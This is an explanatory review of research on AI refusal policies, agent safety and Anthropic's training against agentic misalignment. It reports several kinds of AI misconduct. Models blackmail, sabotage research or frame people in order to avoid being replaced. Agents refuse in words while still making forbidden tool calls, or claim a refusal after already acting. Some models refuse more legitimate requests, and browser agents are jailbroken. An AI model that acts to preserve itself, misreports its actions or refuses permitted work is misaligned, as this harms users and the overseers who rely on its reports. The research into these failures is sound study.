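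*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by listing what each answer must include and leave out. The researchers generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in total. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks a company's assistant about lunch options. The assistant may describe the company's products but may not give personal medical advice, so it should describe the lunches and leave out the health advice.

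When only one rule applied at a time, the five models they tested this way made errors on just 2% to 4% of requests. Errors were far more common when several rules applied at once:

| Model | All combined-rule requests | Requests where a condition must be met first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.9% | 39.7% |
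| Qwen3.5 | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 49.7% |

Nearly all the requests involved two or three rules. A model with an independent 4.15% chance of error on each of three rules would fail on about 12% of the requests. Every model did worse than that, so much of the difficulty must come from combining the rules. When a model failed, it usually followed either the permissions or the prohibitions but not both, so it included forbidden details or left out permitted information.

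The rates don't represent ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures. In a comparison on two models, requests that a language model wrote directly from the companies' rules produced a 4% error rate, compared with 32% for the full method. However, the judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on these requests are probably higher than those in the table. Requests that involve several rules are common, making up 47.6% of 1,000 real conversations with deployed chatbots, and errors were about three times as frequent in them.

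*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which covers 300 custom policies in 30 business areas, reports that leading models follow these policies much less reliably over several turns of conversation than in a single turn.

Having the model reason more when it answers may help. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang and colleagues who developed CoSA) gave 33 models the rules for five uses, such as children's stories and travel planning. An answer that broke any safety rule scored zero, and other answers scored from 0.3 to 1 depending on how many of the remaining rules they followed. Most models averaged below 65%, while GPT-5-chat reached 82%. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 51% to 63%, without any training, when it worked on the task first, then on the safety rules, and finally checked everything together. Many of the harmful requests were disguised, so some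 failures may be due more to weakness against jailbreaks than to neglect of the rules.

### Limits that no customer can lift

CoSA has no category that is permanently forbidden. One of its 256 sets of permissions allows all eight risks, and only the provider's review would stop a customer from using it. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, instead train some prohibitions into the model and leave the rest adjustable. Their model, PACT, is based on Qwen3-8B and works in this order:

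1. It checks the request against a fixed list that includes child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons.
2. If the request falls under that list, the model refuses or redirects the user, whatever the customer has written.
3. Otherwise, it reads the customer's own risk categories, each marked "comply", "guide" or "reject", and does what the matching category requires.

Some training examples include a customer's instruction to permit something on the fixed list, followed by a refusal.

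Si and colleagues tested the adjustable part on 5,361 requests from five risk categories that weren't in training. PACT's advantage was on content the customer had allowed, where its CoSA-Score was 0.885, compared with 0.541 for the best of the other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the customer wanted the model to redirect the user, PACT scored lower than gpt-oss-20b (0.228 against 0.309). The same in-house model wrote these test requests and most of the training requests, which probably made the test easier for PACT. On CoSApien, PACT did no better than an earlier model from the same group that can't read customers' categories (0.680 against 0.685).

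PACT names the risk and looks up the required action before answering. Without these steps, its average score on the new categories fell from 0.557 to 0.234. In Ri and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reasoning about safety often had little effect on the decision, perhaps because their models weren't looking up a rule that changed from one request to the next.

Customers can't formally switch off the fixed list, which Si and colleagues describe as impossible to override. But following the list is still learned behaviour, and a jailbreak can get past it. On CoSApien requests that a customer had allowed but that fell under the fixed list, PACT's answers were safe 83% of the time. On WildJailbreak, with only the fixed list in force, they were safe 88% of the time.

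A longer fixed list also leaves customers less to change. PACT's list has at least 18 categories, including a broad one for help with violence, and Si and colleagues admit that the boundary between fixed and adjustable risks has grey areas. The violence category could block legitimate requests from users of a self-defence school or a knife-fighting game, and neither business would be able to change that.

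Anthropic's absolute prohibitions cover much less. Its 2026 constitution for Claude is a general statement of how the model should behave, unlike the lists, also called constitutions, that define its filters. It sets out how Claude should weigh the interests of Anthropic, *operators* (businesses that build products on the model) and users. Anthropic can add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and Claude should put these ahead of ordinary helpfulness, so operators have less room to adjust refusals there. A few "hard constraints" override all of this, and nobody can lift them. One forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026).

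Anthropic explains that strict rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in unforeseen situations, so it mostly relies on Claude's judgement. This gives operators more flexibility than a long fixed list would, but makes it harder for them to predict how much a new instruction will change what the model refuses. Rewriting the system prompt also doesn't change what Anthropic's separate filters for chemical weapons classify as harmful.

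## From chat to tools: what Anthropic found after Claude 4

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, nothing further happens, but an agent can refuse in words and still carry out the request, because it produces text and tool calls separately. In 2024, when most refusal training consisted of chat, two research teams tested whether refusals carried over to agents and found that they only partly did.

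*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 harmful tasks, each written in one version for a chatbot and another for a browser agent. For example, a request to draft a scam email became an instruction to write one and send it. With one direct request per task and no jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B changed least between the two settings, attempting 11% and 10% of the tasks as browser agents.

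Agents read long web pages, so input length might have caused the change. To check, Kumar and colleagues put the code of a Wikipedia page, about 25,000 tokens, before the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 became clearly more willing to help. The researchers suspect that agents also refuse less often because their inputs are more complicated, with page contents and a history of past actions, and because refusal training includes few harmful browser tasks.

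The other team, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), found a smaller gap. In *AgentHarm*, they gave agents harmful tasks that take several tool calls, then wrote similar tasks that a chatbot could answer directly. (Andriushchenko also co-wrote the past-tense study.) GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat tasks. Three Claude models each refused about 7 percentage points more of the chat tasks, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of 44 tasks, so the difference would be only three tasks.

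Part of the gap may come from how researchers prompt agents. The *AgentHarm* system prompt told the model to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusals on the main set of agent tasks rose from 48.9% to 82.6%.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Newer models still have the problem. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as agents in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and law, with mock tools that gave access to sensitive records. Most of the harmful requests used a known jailbreak technique. These are the shares of runs in which the model made no forbidden tool call:

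| Model | Ordinary system prompt | With a safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude's lead comes mostly from not using tools at all, which happened in 74% of its runs with the ordinary prompt. For every model, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one tool call were free of forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore warn against reading the table as a ranking of judgement. But not using tools is also the right response to a harmful request, so counting only the runs with tool calls excludes many correct refusals. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but a model that never used tools would get the same result. To tell judgement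 from general reluctance, one would need to know how often Claude used its tools for legitimate requests.

Some models refused in their final message after making a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 text refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. The scoring is strict, though, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counts as forbidden. A model that opened a file, saw its contents and declined to pass them on would count as refusing in words only. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a less ambiguous case, in which a browser agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote and submitted a spam review, then replied that it couldn't help with submitting spam.

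A test based only on the final message would record both cases as refusals. The same mistake can affect safety training if the grader rewards a refusal without checking what the agent did before refusing.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the same harmful requests in chat and with tools, as the 2024 studies had. Their main measure is

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / requests refused in chat

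They tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 384 harmful requests:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The measure counts disagreements in one direction only. Command R failed to refuse 33% of the requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on 11%, so having tools didn't make it more harmful overall. Only Qwen3 and Llama made unsafe calls on more requests than they failed to refuse in chat. The requests in the tool setting also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and new wording alone can change whether a model refuses.

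Gupta and colleagues then looked at each model's refusal direction, the internal pattern associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains part of the failure, but strengthening it makes agents less useful.

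### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Anthropic found the same gap through a different kind of failure. In 2025 it published tests in which a model managing a fictional company's email learns that the company plans to replace it and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 and models from other developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic calls this *agentic misalignment*, harmful conduct that an agent chooses to protect itself or its goals. Nobody in the scenario asks for blackmail, so the model has no harmful request to refuse.

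In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities had caused it, or the safety training had left a gap. They now mostly blame the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what it learned from its original training documents, which include a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

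The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Better safety examples and extra documents added before chat training each reduced the misconduct. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness also reduced it, even in a model without these additions, which would be odd if that training were the cause. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI system had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

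### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

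For the next version, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote the training answers, then deleted the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and avoid deception. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation at more length, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

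| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Good conduct in near-copies of the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Every assistant in the first two sets of examples behaves properly, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how the answers present the decision. The amount of data doesn't explain it, because the pattern was similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 transcripts. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, which is the most likely explanation, although the answers with reasons may also have been clearer or more consistent. The reasons appear in the visible answer because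 the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning stage in all these examples.

When Anthropic's researchers selected training transcripts with the preference model that scored answers in Claude's reinforcement learning, misconduct fell even less than with the first set of transcripts. They suspect that this model, like Claude, was poor at identifying the right behavior in such scenarios. If so, more training with the same preference model might not have fixed the problem.

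### Three million tokens of advice

In the last row of the table, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding someone's oversight. For example, a restaurant owner might ask whether to backdate a fire inspection to open on time. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to replace it.

Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that misconduct fell to zero, but their later figures imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour.

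Training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misconduct on that broader assessment. Anthropic had already released two models trained partly this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training. The two models differ in other ways, but a developer who relied on the blackmail test would have seen little to worry about in Sonnet 4.5.

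To produce good advice, the researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections and generated dilemmas relevant to each one. Claude wrote and revised the user's message, then answered it under a system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

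They then left out one step at a time. Without the revision of the user's message, the trained model's misconduct rate was 2%, too close to 1% to distinguish. Without the final rewriting of the answer, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

The advice format did very little by itself, and nearly all of the benefit depended on how well the answers expressed the constitution. This fits the view that models learn from reasons, but the rewriting could also have improved the advice itself. Training on the rewritten advice without the explanations would separate the two effects.

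### Documents, stories and tools with nothing to do

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model falls back on in unfamiliar settings. They took a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, and trained it on artificial documents before teaching it to chat. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution. Others were fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations and none aimed at the blackmail test. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the previous experiments because this is the blackmail test alone, on models with only light chat training.)

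Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while a chat transcript might teach a model that the assistant makes up answers about itself.

Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had done more than memorise it. But the models also differed in how much training they received, and training on more documents could improve memory and conduct separately. There is also some evidence that the models don't fully internalise what they are taught. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

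The advantage from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. This matters for a released model because developers usually do a lot more training after such a stage.

The study's smallest change is the most relevant to the move from chat to tools. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness mostly used harmful requests or jailbreak attempts with little or no system prompt. The researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. None of these examples required the model to act as an agent, yet its misconduct in the agent tests fell faster during training than when it trained on plain chat.

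*Teaching Claude Why* describes this reduction as substantial in its introduction but as "small but significant" in its results section, and the second description seems safer. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. The change still takes little work, because a developer can make it without writing any new harmful requests.

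### Model spec midtraining

Another Anthropic team turned the training on documents into a general method. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that examples fit more than one rule, as the refusal to help with a car break-in did. The method adds a stage between the original training on text and the training on examples. In this stage, the model reads many artificial documents that discuss its *model spec*, the developer's written account of how it should behave and why.

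They first tested it on an artificial problem, using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Each copy showed its value more strongly than a copy trained only on the documents.

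The two copies were trained on the same examples but learned different lessons, so the difference must have come from the documents. This suggests that in safety training, an explanation given in advance could make a model less likely to react to cue words, though a result about cheese may not carry over to requests about burglary.

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting goals. It explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained the models on the documents first, then on single-turn conversations without any agent tasks, and tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. They compared this method with the supervised part of deliberative alignment.

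| Model | Misconduct before | Deliberative alignment, supervised part | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the examples worked far better than training on either alone. The combination beat deliberative alignment by a wide margin on Qwen2.5 and by a modest one on Qwen3, a newer model that can reason before it answers. The margin also shrank as the number of examples grew. Li and colleagues varied the examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the largest sets, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, provided the examples included written reasoning. Both versions were then near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. With fewer examples, the documents made a large difference. On Qwen3, adding them gave similar results with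 about a tenth as many examples that included reasoning, though this comparison doesn't count the extra training on the documents.

The tests were much further from the training in form than in subject. The models went from short chats to long tasks with tools, but the spec deals with the same motives that the test scenarios provoke. OpenAI's own study of training on "aligned documents" found no effect on tests of agents, possibly in part because documents about good behaviour in general have less effect than documents about the particular temptation in the test.

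The method also gives developers a way to compare kinds of written policy. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added many detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct. They differed more on a particular failure, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

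| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Longer lists of rules helped here, although Jin and colleagues found that detailed rules in the prompt made two Llama models easier to attack. The same amount of text helped more when it explained the rules. A model given only the wording of a rule can interpret it to permit what it was about to do, and explaining the reason for the rule makes that harder.

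### Misconduct and jailbreaks

These experiments don't show how well the trained models refuse listed harms. In the blackmail test, the model comes up with the harmful act itself, whereas in a jailbreak a user asks for harmful help and disguises the request. A model could learn never to blackmail an executive and still help a polite user break into someone else's house. What it learned about honesty and oversight might carry over to such requests, but that would have to be tested separately.

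Anthropic also designed the scenarios, trained the models and ran the tests. Most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models. Every Claude model since Opus 4.5 has had this kind of training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the misconduct tests, but Anthropic changed many other things between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say the score doesn't guarantee the same result in situations their tests don't cover.

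Anthropic's later reports suggest that good conduct and refusal don't always improve together. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on an automated audit of misconduct, but it gave bad answers to harmful requests in single-turn chat somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as those models, so the weakness in chat didn't show up in its work as an agent. It was also more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, which would help an attacker who pretends to be a security tester.

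Agents that get better at refusing harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a problem when it is narrow, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. That fits the earlier repairs for past-tense questions and for close variants of an observed attack. The researchers avoid this approach for blackmail because they see it as one symptom of a broader failure. Training on copies of the blackmail test could remove the symptom and leave Anthropic with no easy way to notice the rest of the failure.
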